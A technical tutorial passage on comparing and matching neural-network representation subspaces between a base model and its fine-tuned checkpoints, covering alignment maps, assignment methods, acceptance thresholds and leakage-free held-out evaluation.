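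An average over hundreds of dimensions can also hide the loss of one. If fine-tuning replaces one of 200 directions with a perpendicular one, the overlap is still 0.995. A property that occupies a single direction, as refusal roughly does, could disappear without noticeably changing the overlap.

### Unequal coordinate scales

Angles depend on the units of each coordinate. In the toy network, e1 and (0.87, 0.5, 0) have an overlap of 0.75. If we multiply the second entry of every activation by 10, e1 doesn't change, but the other direction becomes (0.87, 5, 0) and the overlap falls to 0.03. If we divide by 10 instead, the overlap rises to 0.997. The network's outputs are the same in all three cases if the readout compensates for the rescaling.

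In real models, some coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than others, and the normalisation steps multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain before the next layer. These gains can change the angle between two directions. No scale is correct for every purpose, but both checkpoints need the same one. One option is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, measured on the analysis training set. Dividing each checkpoint's coordinates by its own standard deviations would remove part of the change we want to measure. The interventions in later steps act on unscaled activations, so the overlap in raw coordinates is also worth reporting.

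### Fitting a rotation

If the coordinates have drifted, the simplest map to fit is a rotation. Let X and Y contain the base and fine-tuned activations on the analysis training set, with one row per token and with each column's mean subtracted. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings XQ as close as possible to Y. The squared error is

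‖XQ − Y‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

because a rotation doesn't change the size of X. Only the last term depends on Q, so we need to maximise the trace. Write the singular value decomposition of XᵀY as LΣMᵀ. The trace then equals tr(ΣZ), where Z = MᵀQᵀL. Since Z is orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity. This gives

Q = LMᵀ.

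A base activation h, written as a row, becomes hQ, and the mapped base subspace is QᵀU.

The four inputs of the toy network have centred activations (±2, ±5, 0). After the 30-degree rotation, XᵀY has singular values 100, 16 and 0. Procrustes recovers the rotation in the plane of e1 and e2 exactly and maps e1 to (0.87, 0.5, 0), so the mapped subspace has an overlap of 1 with V. The third singular value is 0 because every activation is zero along the third axis, so Q can map e3 to either e3 or −e3 without changing the error.

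This ambiguity is much worse in a large model. With n tokens, the centred matrix XᵀY has rank at most n − 1. For 500 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,597 singular values are 0, and Q can rotate the corresponding directions in any way. If the base subspace extends into those directions, Q maps part of it arbitrarily.

Using more tokens than dimensions removes the exact ties, but directions with little variance remain poorly determined because Procrustes minimises total error, which the largest components dominate. Adding a penalty λ‖Q − I‖²_F for moving away from the identity reduces this problem. The derivation stays the same except that we decompose XᵀY + λI. In the toy network, the penalty keeps e3 in place but makes the fitted rotation slightly smaller than 30 degrees.

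### Why the identity map is the baseline

The two checkpoints start out with shared coordinates, so the natural default is the identity map, which means comparing them directly. A fitted map is worth using only if it beats the identity on held-out inputs, and for closely related models it often doesn't.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, compared maps between the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B and those of its mathematics version, which was trained further on mathematical text. One of these maps, a signed permutation, reorders the coordinates and flips some of their signs. Sweeney fitted the maps on encyclopedia text and used them to transfer three kinds of object from one model to the other: LoRA adapters for classifying sentiment, a sparse autoencoder, and vectors for steering sentiment.

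| Transfer | Identity | Signed permutation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, maths to base (accuracy; 0.549 without it) | 0.844 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| Adapter, base to maths (accuracy; 0.630 without it) | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Autoencoder, base to maths (error; lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.942 | 1.115 |
| Steering, base to maths (effect) | 1.176 | 1.144 | 1.342 |
| Steering, maths to base (effect) | 0.938 | 0.851 | 0.794 |

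The identity did best in four of the five rows. The differences between adapters are too small to matter, but the difference for the autoencoder is large. With the fitted rotation, the autoencoder's error exceeded 1, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. The rotation probably fitted peculiarities of the text used to estimate it.

The ranking reverses for models from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 70,000 activations and measured how much held-out variance each explained. The identity scored −0.97, far worse than a constant guess, while a rotation scored 0.15 and a ridge regression (a linear map with a penalty on large coefficients) scored 0.47. The best map therefore depends on how the two models are related, and a fine-tuned model is usually close enough to its base for the identity to be competitive with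 fitted maps.

### Signed permutations along the training path

Sweeney considers signed permutations because of RMSNorm, the normalisation step in Llama and Qwen models. RMSNorm divides an activation by its root mean square, then multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. A rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged but mixes coordinates with different gains. Sweeney proves that if we don't fold the gains into the neighbouring weights, and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, signed permutations are the only orthogonal maps that preserve the computation exactly.

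To fit a signed permutation, we compute C = XᵀY and find the permutation π that maximises Σᵢ |C_{i,π(i)}|. We then flip each coordinate whose matched entry is negative. The absolute value matters because a flipped coordinate correlates negatively with its true partner. In tests with a known relabelling on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, matching on C recovered only about half the permutation, while matching on |C| recovered all of it.

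This procedure matched 96.2% of coordinates to themselves between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, and all of them between several base models and their instruction-tuned versions. It also correctly identified Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the parent of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Every coordinate matched itself in the parent, compared with 91.5% in a sibling model and 0.2% in a model from an earlier generation.

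These figures support a shared coordinate system, but they are a coarse test of whether a subspace moved. In the toy network, the 30-degree rotation gives C diagonal entries of 13.9 and 86.6 and off-diagonal entries of 8 and −50. The best signed permutation is therefore the identity, so the procedure detects no change in any coordinate even though the overlap has fallen to 0.75.

After long training, the two endpoints may be too different to match reliably. An alternative is to match consecutive checkpoints, which are easier to match because they differ less, and multiply the resulting maps. Sweeney tested this on fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B by trying to recover the correspondence between the coordinates of two different runs. Sweeney began each run with a random signed permutation, recorded it as the correct answer, and saved a checkpoint every two steps.

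For Qwen after 1,500 steps, the composed maps recovered 91.1% of coordinates on average, compared with 60.3% for matching the two final checkpoints directly. Matching each final checkpoint straight to the base model and combining the two maps recovered only 11.4%.

For Llama, composition scored higher at 200 steps (88.6% against 70.8%) but lower at 1,500 (66.9% against 70.3%). In the worst Llama run, two steps near the 310th scrambled almost all of the 2,048 coordinates. The maps for nearly all later steps were exact, but multiplying by them couldn't undo the earlier errors.

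Keeping the permutation from step 0 was the best method in every case, and that permutation stayed 100% correct. Training never relabelled the coordinates, so all the errors came from estimation. Ordinary fine-tuning has no initial relabelling, so keeping the step-0 map means using the identity.

The amount of data also matters. Sweeney reports that around 500 tokens were enough for consecutive checkpoints, but that matches between ordinary models and their fine-tuned descendants became stable only at 36,000 to 99,000 tokens.

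### Affine maps and drifting probes

An affine map sends h to hA + b, where A can be any d-by-d matrix and b is a constant vector. Unlike a rotation, it can stretch, shrink and skew the space. We fit it by least squares to the same paired activations. With fewer tokens than dimensions, an unpenalised affine map can usually fit the training activations perfectly, even if we shuffle the rows of Y so that the pairs no longer correspond. In that case, a low training error is not evidence of a real correspondence, so we judge the map by its error on held-out inputs.

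An affine map also transforms directions of change differently from probe weights. If two base activations differ by δ, the mapped activations differ by δA, but a probe with weight vector a needs the new weights A⁻¹a to give the same reading. With a rotation Q, the two rules agree because the inverse of Q is its transpose. With an affine map, the researcher has to decide whether to treat the base subspace as directions of change, such as a difference of means, or as probe weights.

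Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a case where the extra flexibility was necessary. The study mainly used small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic stories, where the correct content of every activation is known. Probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training and also failed on models trained from other random seeds.

Dingeto then fitted affine maps on about 7,000 pairs of activations, without labels. The maps restored the probes' original accuracy in all nine cases, three from continued training and six between seeds. The information had therefore survived in a different form.

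Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Corrections of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing, while non-orthogonal corrections of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it. These results cover three pairs of models, only one of which came from continued training. They suggest that drift need not be a pure rotation, but they are weak evidence about what form drift usually takes within a training run.

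The result seems to conflict with Sweeney's, where the identity worked well. A small network trained from scratch probably changes more in 1,500 steps than a large pretrained model does in fine-tuning, and a probe for one specific fact is more sensitive to small movements than a match between whole coordinates. But Dingeto cites concurrent work by Duan that reports the same drift and repair in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, so size alone may not explain the difference.

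### Same place up to the map

A high overlap between U and V before alignment means that the subspace stayed in nearly the same place, whereas a high overlap after alignment means only that the map takes U close to V. In the toy network, the overlap after Procrustes is 1 whether fine-tuning rotated the activations by 30 degrees or by 90. To track the movement, researchers can report the overlaps between U and V, between the mapped subspace QᵀU and V, and between U and QᵀU. For the 30-degree rotation, these are 0.75, 1 and 0.75.

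Some similarity scores have this tolerance built in. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Prasanth K also reports, is

‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

If Y is any rotation of X, the score is exactly 1. CKA therefore can't tell us whether a subspace stayed put.

The strength of the evidence from a high mapped overlap depends on the inputs used to fit the map. If the researcher fitted the map on a wide range of text, a high overlap means that the subspace moved together with the rest of the activation space. If the inputs varied mainly in the property under study, a high overlap is much weaker evidence of this, because the map was fitted mainly to match that property between the checkpoints.

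A map can also hide the loss of a representation. If the fine-tuned model no longer represents a property, the best affine map will shrink the base direction towards zero, because nothing in Y corresponds to it. Rescaling the result to unit length then makes what was mostly noise look like an ordinary direction. Researchers can detect this by checking the length of each column of AᵀU before rescaling. This check doesn't work for a rotation, which preserves length and so produces a full-length direction even if the representation has vanished.

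Fitting a fresh probe to the fine-tuned model is also a useful check, because no map can restore lost information. In Dingeto's experiment on Pythia-160M, an extra training objective made certain words easy to read from a middle layer, and ordinary fine-tuning then continued without that objective. Dingeto fitted new probes at every stage, and their accuracy at identifying which of 64 words was present at a given position fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps and to 17% after 2,000. The information was no longer linearly readable, so realigning the old probes wouldn't have helped.

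### Fitting the map through behaviour

The maps so far try to reproduce activations, whether or not the network uses them. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, instead fits a map by its effect on behaviour. Model Alignment Search (MAS) extends distributed alignment search to several models. Each model i gets its own matrix Qᵢ, a rotation multiplied by a single number. To carry content from a source input in model j to a receiving input in model i, MAS computes

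h_new = Qᵢ⁻¹ [(I − D) Qᵢ h_r + D Qⱼ h_s],

where D is a diagonal matrix that selects the shared dimensions. If i and j are the same model, this is the interchange intervention from before. Gradient descent adjusts the matrices so that the receiving model produces the correct counterfactual output. For two checkpoints, training covers all four combinations: within the base model, within the fine-tuned model, and from each to the other. Grant reports the accuracy of the worst combination on held-out interventions.

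MAS differs from model stitching, which Chen and colleagues used to transfer autoencoders, in that it intervenes within each model. Stitching maps one model's entire activation into another and runs the second model from there. Suppose the source model has a copy of the property along e2, but its readout ignores e2. A stitching map can use this copy to produce the right output in the other model, so the models appear to share a representation that only one of them uses. MAS would penalise using e2, because patching it within the source model has no effect.

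Grant compared the methods on small recurrent networks that had learned to count up to 20 tokens and then produce the same number. MAS and ordinary distributed alignment search could reduce the relevant subspace to about four dimensions, while stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2. Grant argues that this is because stitching replaces the whole receiving state, so it needs only one activation that works for each output and can ignore the natural variation in the receiving model. Successful stitching between checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the model still uses a representation after fine-tuning.

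MAS can also distinguish models that represent the same variable in different ways. Grant trained some networks to respond with the full count, some with the count modulo 4, and others with the count rounded to a multiple of 3. Distributed alignment search found a subspace for the number in each network. But transfers between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than the within-network results would predict if all the networks represented numbers in the same way.

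The only test on fine-tuned language models used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Grant fine-tuned copies to be toxic or non-toxic, with three random seeds each. For toxic models, exchanging activations was more successful with other toxic models than with non-toxic ones. For non-toxic models, success didn't differ significantly between toxic and non-toxic partners. Grant didn't compare either group with the original model.

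MAS needs pairs of inputs with known counterfactual answers, and Grant acknowledges that the method can't guarantee the removal of irrelevant activity from the shared dimensions. Because MAS fits its map to the results of interventions, any test of causal survival with that map needs new inputs that weren't used to fit it.

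## Matching subspaces with training data only

Fitting subspaces to each checkpoint separately gives two lists with no common order. Matching decides which fine-tuned subspace, if any, corresponds to each base subspace. It has four steps, all of which use only the analysis training set:

1. Compute the similarity between every base subspace and every fine-tuned subspace, and put the results in a table.
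2. Choose the pairs with the highest total similarity, using each subspace at most once.
3. Reject weak pairs and leave their subspaces unmatched.
4. Freeze the subspaces, any alignment map, the similarity measure, the threshold and the list of pairs.

A researcher who adjusts the threshold after seeing held-out scores has fitted it to the held-out set.

Matching subspaces is fairly easy here because both checkpoints process the same inputs, so we can score each pair of subspaces on its own. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) aligned text-embedding models without shared texts, and so had to match clusters by their similarities to other clusters in the same model. Dar looked for the permutation π that maximises Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j)). This quadratic assignment problem has no known efficient exact solution, so Dar ran an approximate search 30 times and kept the best result. With shared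 inputs, we only need to maximise Σᵢ S(i, π(i)), which we can do exactly and quickly.

### Choosing a similarity measure

Projector overlap compares the positions of two subspaces but not their content. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the toy network's representations by 60 degrees in the plane of e1 and e2. The content of e1 moves to (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the content of e2 to (−0.87, 0.5, 0). The overlaps of e1 with these directions are 0.25 and 0.75, so projector overlap matches e1 to the direction that now holds the content of e2. Fitting an alignment map first would correct this.

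Overlap can also be high because of how the researcher fitted the subspaces. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tracked an SAE for Pythia-160M while the SAE trained. After training, its 2,048 decoder directions still matched those of its random initialisation with an average cosine of 0.895, whereas unrelated random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.1. Two SAEs with the same initialisation could therefore appear to match even if they had learned different features. *Feature Lottery?* matches features by their activity on a fixed set of inputs rather than by their decoder directions.

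For single directions, we correlate u·h in the base model with v·h in the fine-tuned model across tokens. On the four balanced toy inputs, the correlation is 1 for the true pairs and 0 for the others, whatever the rotation. For larger subspaces, the coordinates depend on the choice of basis, so we use canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of each subspace's coordinates that correlate most strongly. CCA ignores variance, so a low-variance shared component counts as much as a high-variance one. With too few tokens, CCA can also produce perfect correlations between unrelated subspaces.

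Matching by correlation fails if the properties don't vary separately across the inputs. If the analysis training set contained only (1, 2, 0) and (5, 12, 0), the first two entries would rise together, every correlation would be 1 in absolute value, and the matching would be arbitrary.

We can also use regression to predict the coordinates of one subspace from those of the other, and use the share of variance explained as the similarity. Unlike the other measures, this one depends on the direction of prediction. On the four toy inputs, the plane of e1 and e2 predicts e1 perfectly, but e1 explains only 4/29, or 14%, of the plane's variance. Large subspaces tend to predict well because they have more coordinates, so we need to compare each score with the scores of random subspaces of the same size. Regression has the same problem as correlation when properties vary together.

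To measure how far subspaces moved, it is better to match them on activity and then report the overlap of the matched pairs. Matching on raw overlap favours subspaces that stayed in place, which makes the finding that "matched subspaces barely moved" partly circular.

None of these measures shows whether the network uses a subspace. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output, as well as how many have high cosine similarity.

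### Solving the assignment

Suppose three base subspaces, A, B and C, have these similarities to three fine-tuned subspaces:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Greedy matching takes the highest entry, removes its row and column, and repeats. It chooses A–1 (0.90) and C–3 (0.60), which leaves B–2 (0.20), for a total of 1.70. The Hungarian method (1955) finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total. It chooses A–2 (0.85), B–1 (0.88) and C–3 (0.60), for a total of 2.33, because the 0.05 lost on A is smaller than the 0.68 gained on B.

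We can check that no matching has a higher total. We assign 0.85, 0.83 and 0.60 to rows A, B and C, and 0.05, 0 and 0 to columns 1, 2 and 3. No entry in the table exceeds the sum of its row and column numbers. A one-to-one matching uses each row and column once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all six numbers, which is 2.33. The Hungarian method searches for such numbers and the matching together.

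The pairing with the highest total can still be wrong. A is slightly more similar to 1 than to 2, and the method pairs it with 2 only because B has no other good partner. If fine-tuning had destroyed B, A's true match could be 1. Repeating the procedure on random resamples of the analysis training set shows how often each pair recurs.

The choice of matching algorithm matters less when most subspaces have one clear partner. Gerasimov and colleagues compared Hungarian matching with a method that pairs each SAE feature with its most similar counterpart, even if several features share that counterpart. Of the features in either matched set, 97.8% were in both.

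*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) made the same comparison on the units of image networks trained from different random initialisations. The two methods agreed for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five. A one-to-one matching would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one.

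### Rejecting weak pairs

An acceptance threshold removes these forced pairs. In Li and colleagues' networks, 17% of units in the first layer and 92% in the fourth had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5.

Applying the threshold before solving the assignment is safer. Suppose subspaces A and B have similarities of (0.90, 0.55) and (0.45, 0.05) to fine-tuned subspaces 1 and 2, and the threshold is 0.5. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives the highest total similarity, 1.00. Rejecting the match between B and 1 afterwards leaves A paired with 2 at 0.55, even though 1 is now free and has a similarity of 0.90 to A. Setting all entries below the threshold to zero before solving pairs A with 1.

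No single threshold suits every measure. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares SAE features before and after removing some of a model's weights, reports results at five cosine thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Its main rule also requires the features to be mutual nearest neighbours (each is the other's best match). In the three-by-three table, this rule accepts A–1 and C–3 but leaves B unmatched, while the Hungarian method with a threshold of 0.5 matches all three. The match rate is 67% or 100% depending on the rule, so a study needs to report both the rule and the threshold.

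A useful threshold for activity-based measures lies between two reference scores. One is the similarity that unrelated activity produces, estimated by shuffling the tokens in one checkpoint. The other is the similarity to expect without fine-tuning, estimated by matching two refits of the base model. The shuffled comparison should repeat the whole search for partners, because picking the best of many candidates inflates the score.

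*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It matches SAE features once by their encoder weights (W_enc) and once by their decoder directions (W_dec), and accepts a pair only if both matchings agree and both cosines exceed the threshold. For subspaces, we could similarly require activity correlation and overlap after alignment to select the same partner.

Strict rules also discard correct pairs. *CHORUS* (2026), a study of decoding what people see from their brain activity, compared full Hungarian matching with mutual nearest neighbours. Hungarian matching kept 200 pairs, 73% of them correct, while mutual nearest neighbours kept about 134, 78% of them correct. The stricter rule therefore lost more than a quarter of the correct pairs to raise precision by about five percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the purpose, because a false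 match leads the researcher to run the later causal test on the wrong subspace, while a missed match makes a surviving subspace look like one that disappeared.

### Splits, merges, births and deaths

If the two checkpoints have different numbers of subspaces, one-to-one matching leaves some unmatched. An unmatched base subspace looks like a death, and an unmatched fine-tuned one looks like a birth, but a split can also produce an apparent birth. Suppose the plane spanned by e1 and e2 is one subspace in the base model, and the lines along e1 and e2 are two separate subspaces in the fine-tuned model. One-to-one matching pairs the plane with one line and counts the other as a birth, even though that line was already in the plane.

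We can detect such cases by calculating overlap in both directions. For a base subspace with k dimensions and a fine-tuned one with l dimensions, let T = ‖UᵀV‖²_F. T/k is the share of the base subspace that lies in the fine-tuned one, and T/l is the share of the fine-tuned subspace that lies in the base one. For the plane and either line, T/k is 0.5 and T/l is 1. Several fine-tuned subspaces that lie almost entirely within one base subspace indicate a split, while several base subspaces that lie almost entirely within one fine-tuned subspace indicate a merge. The expected T/k for random subspaces is l/d, so larger fine-tuned subspaces need a higher baseline.

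This test can't detect births or deaths if the subspaces divide up the whole activation space, as they do in neighbor distance minimization. The values of T/k for one base subspace then always add up to 1, even if the fine-tuned model has lost the information that subspace contained. Only the activity within the subspaces can show the loss.

Other methods match groups of neurons directly. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines a match between a group X in one network and a group Y in another. Each neuron's activity vector in X must be a linear combination of those in Y, with an error of at most a fraction ε of the vector's length, and vice versa. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all neurons and repeatedly removes any that can't be approximated this way from the other network's remaining neurons, until there are none left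 to remove. It then looks for a smallest match containing a chosen neuron by removing more neurons for as long as the chosen one stays matched.

After a 30-degree rotation in the toy network, the first entry of the fine-tuned activation is a mixture of the first two base entries. Neither of the first two fine-tuned entries exactly matches a single base entry, but the two pairs match exactly. The algorithm would also work on subspaces if we removed all of a subspace's coordinates at once. When ε is above 0, though, a neuron can belong to several smallest matches, so the grouping isn't always unique.

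Wang and colleagues found little similarity between most convolutional layers of separately trained image networks. In *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, Johnson (2019) objects that networks can have identical outputs even when a hidden layer has no match. A missing match between checkpoints therefore doesn't show that the model's behaviour has changed.

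Sparse regression is another option. Li and colleagues predicted each unit from the other network's units, with an L1 penalty to keep most weights at zero. With their chosen settings, each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for deeper layers were poor even without the penalty. For subspaces, we could penalise whole blocks of weights, so that each fine-tuned subspace depends on only a few base subspaces.

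In *Harmony in Diversity*, Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues (2024) used CCA instead of one-to-one matching to align separately trained networks before averaging their weights. They argue that what a single neuron computes in one network may be spread over several neurons in another. Averaging after CCA alignment produced better networks than averaging after permutation alignment. This shows that linear combinations can capture correspondences that permutations miss, but CCA doesn't produce a list of matched subspaces.

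A subspace may also have moved to another layer, in which case a comparison within one layer would wrongly suggest that it had not survived. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned maps that predict each layer of one language model from several layers of another. Limiting the map to one source layer reduced accuracy on every retrieval measure across 42 pairs of models. Matching a base model to its fine-tuned version probably requires less flexibility, but neighbouring layers are still worth checking.

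Many apparent births and deaths come from refitting the subspaces, as the comparison of SAEs with different seeds showed. These unstable features also tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and that removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. A plain count of births and deaths can therefore exaggerate how much the model changed, so we should also report how much of the activations' variance the unmatched subspaces explain.

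### Consecutive checkpoints or only the endpoints

If we have intermediate checkpoints, we can match each checkpoint's subspaces to the next one's, as Sweeney did with coordinates, and follow the links from the base model to the final one. Each match is easier, but errors accumulate. If each link is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 50 links is entirely correct only about 61% of the time. One bad match can also ruin the rest of the chain, as it did in Sweeney's worst Llama run.

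Even a chain without errors can connect subspaces that don't overlap. If the direction in the toy network rotates by 10 degrees between checkpoints, each consecutive overlap is 0.97, but after nine steps the overlap with the original direction is 0. Chaining and endpoint matching are both correct here, since chaining tracks the continuous change and endpoint matching compares only the first and last directions.

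The same thing can happen to the content. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between two centred activity vectors. Two such links can leave the ends of a chain 120 degrees apart, a correlation of −0.5. To guarantee a positive correlation after five links, each link would need a correlation above about 0.95. We should therefore also correlate the two ends of every chain directly.

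Chaining matches in a loop back to the starting network can reveal errors. *C^2M^3* (Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues, 2024) tested an existing method on three separately trained networks by matching the neurons of A to B, B to C and C back to A. This should have returned A unchanged, but the resulting weights were about 41 units from the originals. The paper's own method matches every network to a shared reference order, which reduces this distance to 0 by design but doesn't guarantee that the matches are correct.

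For fine-tuning, we can compare the chained match with a direct match between the base and final models. If they disagree, we can check the link where the chain's correlation with the base model drops.

### Feature life histories in Pythia

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) built a complete tracking system of this kind. They took seven checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from random initialisation (step 0) to the end of training (step 143,000), and trained a separate SAE on each of four layers at each checkpoint.

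They then used the Hungarian method to match features between consecutive checkpoints by the correlation of their activity on 20,000 token positions, and accepted pairs with r of at least 0.5. An accepted match counts as stable, an unmatched new feature as born, and an unmatched old feature as dead. A lineage is a chain of stable matches that starts at a feature's birth.

Survival depended strongly on how broadly a feature responded at step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features in the broadest quarter had lineages that lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of those in the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

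Part of this gap may come from the criteria. A feature counts as alive only if it is active on at least 100 of the 20,000 sampled positions (0.5%), so a small change can make a narrow feature appear to die. To interpret the survival rates, we would also need the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint.

Stecher and colleagues focused on lineages that were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. There were 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Of the 51, 73% were already present at step 1,000. This share rose to 86% when they required five checkpoints and to 100% when they required all six. They take this as evidence that the finding is robust, but the 100% figure is true by definition, because a lineage present at all six checkpoints must be present at step 1,000.

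Joint ablation suggests that the lineages identify features that are important for prediction. Removing all 51 features in the smaller model raised the prediction loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of broad but less persistent features, though the confidence intervals overlapped. In the larger model, the increases were 0.52 and 0.14, and the intervals did not overlap.

At step 1,000, the persistent features' activity already resembled their final activity, but their decoder directions were nearly unrelated to the final ones. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction. But they selected these lineages by activity correlation, which favours features with stable activity and so biases the comparison with direction. Still, matching on direction would have missed many of these lineages.

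A failing SAE can make it look as if a model has lost most of its features. In the last layer studied in Pythia-160M, the number of active SAE features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's overall loss kept improving. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE on ten times as much data made its reconstruction only about as good as the average, and it still had just 38 active features. The activations had changed in a way that this kind of SAE could no longer describe well, so the disappearance of its features doesn't show that the model lost the corresponding information.

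These results come from pretraining, where the model starts with random weights and features appear about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, usually takes fewer steps and often uses a different kind of text, so we can't infer from these survival rates how many features survive fine-tuning. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning rotates decoder directions while preserving what the persistent features respond to, but they didn't test this on a fine-tuned model.

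## Checking the match on held-out data

Matching picks the best of many candidates for each base subspace, so the winning score is too high on the inputs used to pick it. Suppose we correlate one base direction with 1,000 unrelated fine-tuned directions over 500 independent tokens. A typical correlation has a magnitude of about 0.04, but the largest of the 1,000 is usually about 0.15. Tokens from the same text aren't independent. If the 500 tokens carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the largest correlation is usually about 0.46, close to the threshold of 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues used. On new inputs, the correlation for the same pair would be about zero.

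Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive how this bias grows. Suppose the scores of unrelated representations have mean μ, and each score exceeds μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of M scores does so is at most M times as large. The expected maximum is therefore at most

μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the part above μ by about 40%. Each further choice adds candidates. A researcher who tries 26 layers, five dimensions and three thresholds has 390 combinations to pick from, before counting the candidate partners within each.

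### Fit, choose, then test once

To keep fitting, selection and testing separate, we split the analysis training set into a fitting part and a selection part, and leave the held-out set untouched. We use the fitting part to estimate the subspaces and any alignment map. We use the selection part to choose the layer, the dimension k and the acceptance threshold, and to check whether a fitted map beats the identity. We then freeze everything and score the matches once on the held-out set. If we change the procedure after that, we need new inputs to test it fairly.

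The subspace dimension k needs particular care because some scores never fall as k grows. For example, adding a direction to a subspace never reduces the share of an activation it captures, even on new inputs, so maximising that share always selects the largest k. We need to choose k by the gain over some baseline instead.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* uses a permutation test to choose k, the dimension of a subspace shared by the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1 70B. The researchers shuffled the order of the inputs separately in each layer, 500 times, and kept only the components that were shared more strongly than 95% of their shuffled counterparts. This left about 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions. A 2,048-dimensional subspace had larger effects when patched but was less consistent between prompts, so the best k depends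 partly on the purpose.

### How a random split leaks

A random split assigns inputs to the fitting set or the held-out set without regard to what they share. If the inputs are related, the held-out set contains near-copies of inputs in the fitting set.

Shared words are one source of leakage. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to recognise categories of vocabulary tokens at 32 checkpoints of a pretraining run. Under a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training split, such as the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side lowered the median accuracy at the final checkpoint by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the random seed, but hardly changed it at steps 256 and 512. The leak therefore raised accuracy more at some checkpoints than at others, and under the random split part of that difference would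 have looked like a change in the model.

Leakage can also occur when questions about the same entity appear in both the training and held-out data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests detectors of false answers on data with several questions about each scientist. One detector scored higher under a random split than under a split that kept all questions about a person on the same side. That comparison also switched from cross-validation to single held-out sets, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

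Neighbouring tokens are a less obvious source of leakage between training and test data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models long sequences from random processes with hidden states, and trained probes to recover the probabilities of those states. These probabilities change slowly, so a random split places each test position between training positions with almost the same answer. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median share of variance explained was only slightly lower on entirely new sequences (0.976) than under the random split (0.986). But for one process in Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell from 0.88 to 0.74. The random split also hid a steady fall in scores for this kind of process as one of its parameters increased.

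Leakage can even lower a score. The data in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) contain two versions of each example, one in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training and one in which it doesn't. A random split often put one version in the probe's training set and the other in the test set, so the probe was tested on near-copies of training inputs with the opposite label. Its accuracy at layer 8 was 0.24, far below chance. Keeping both versions of each example in the same set raised it to 0.56, so the first score was a poor basis for choosing a layer.

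The solution in each case is to identify what the inputs share and keep all the inputs that share it on the same side of the split. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses prompts written from templates set in eight kinds of scenario, such as a company or a laboratory. It trains probes on seven kinds and tests them on the eighth, repeating this until each kind has been held out once.

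Splitting data by group is harder when an input belongs to more than one group. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), each item is a pair of words with a relation between them. To keep the sets strictly separate, the researchers divided the words into training and test words and discarded every pair with one of each, which left them with less data. Templates filled with names raise the same problem, because the held-out set needs both new templates and new names.

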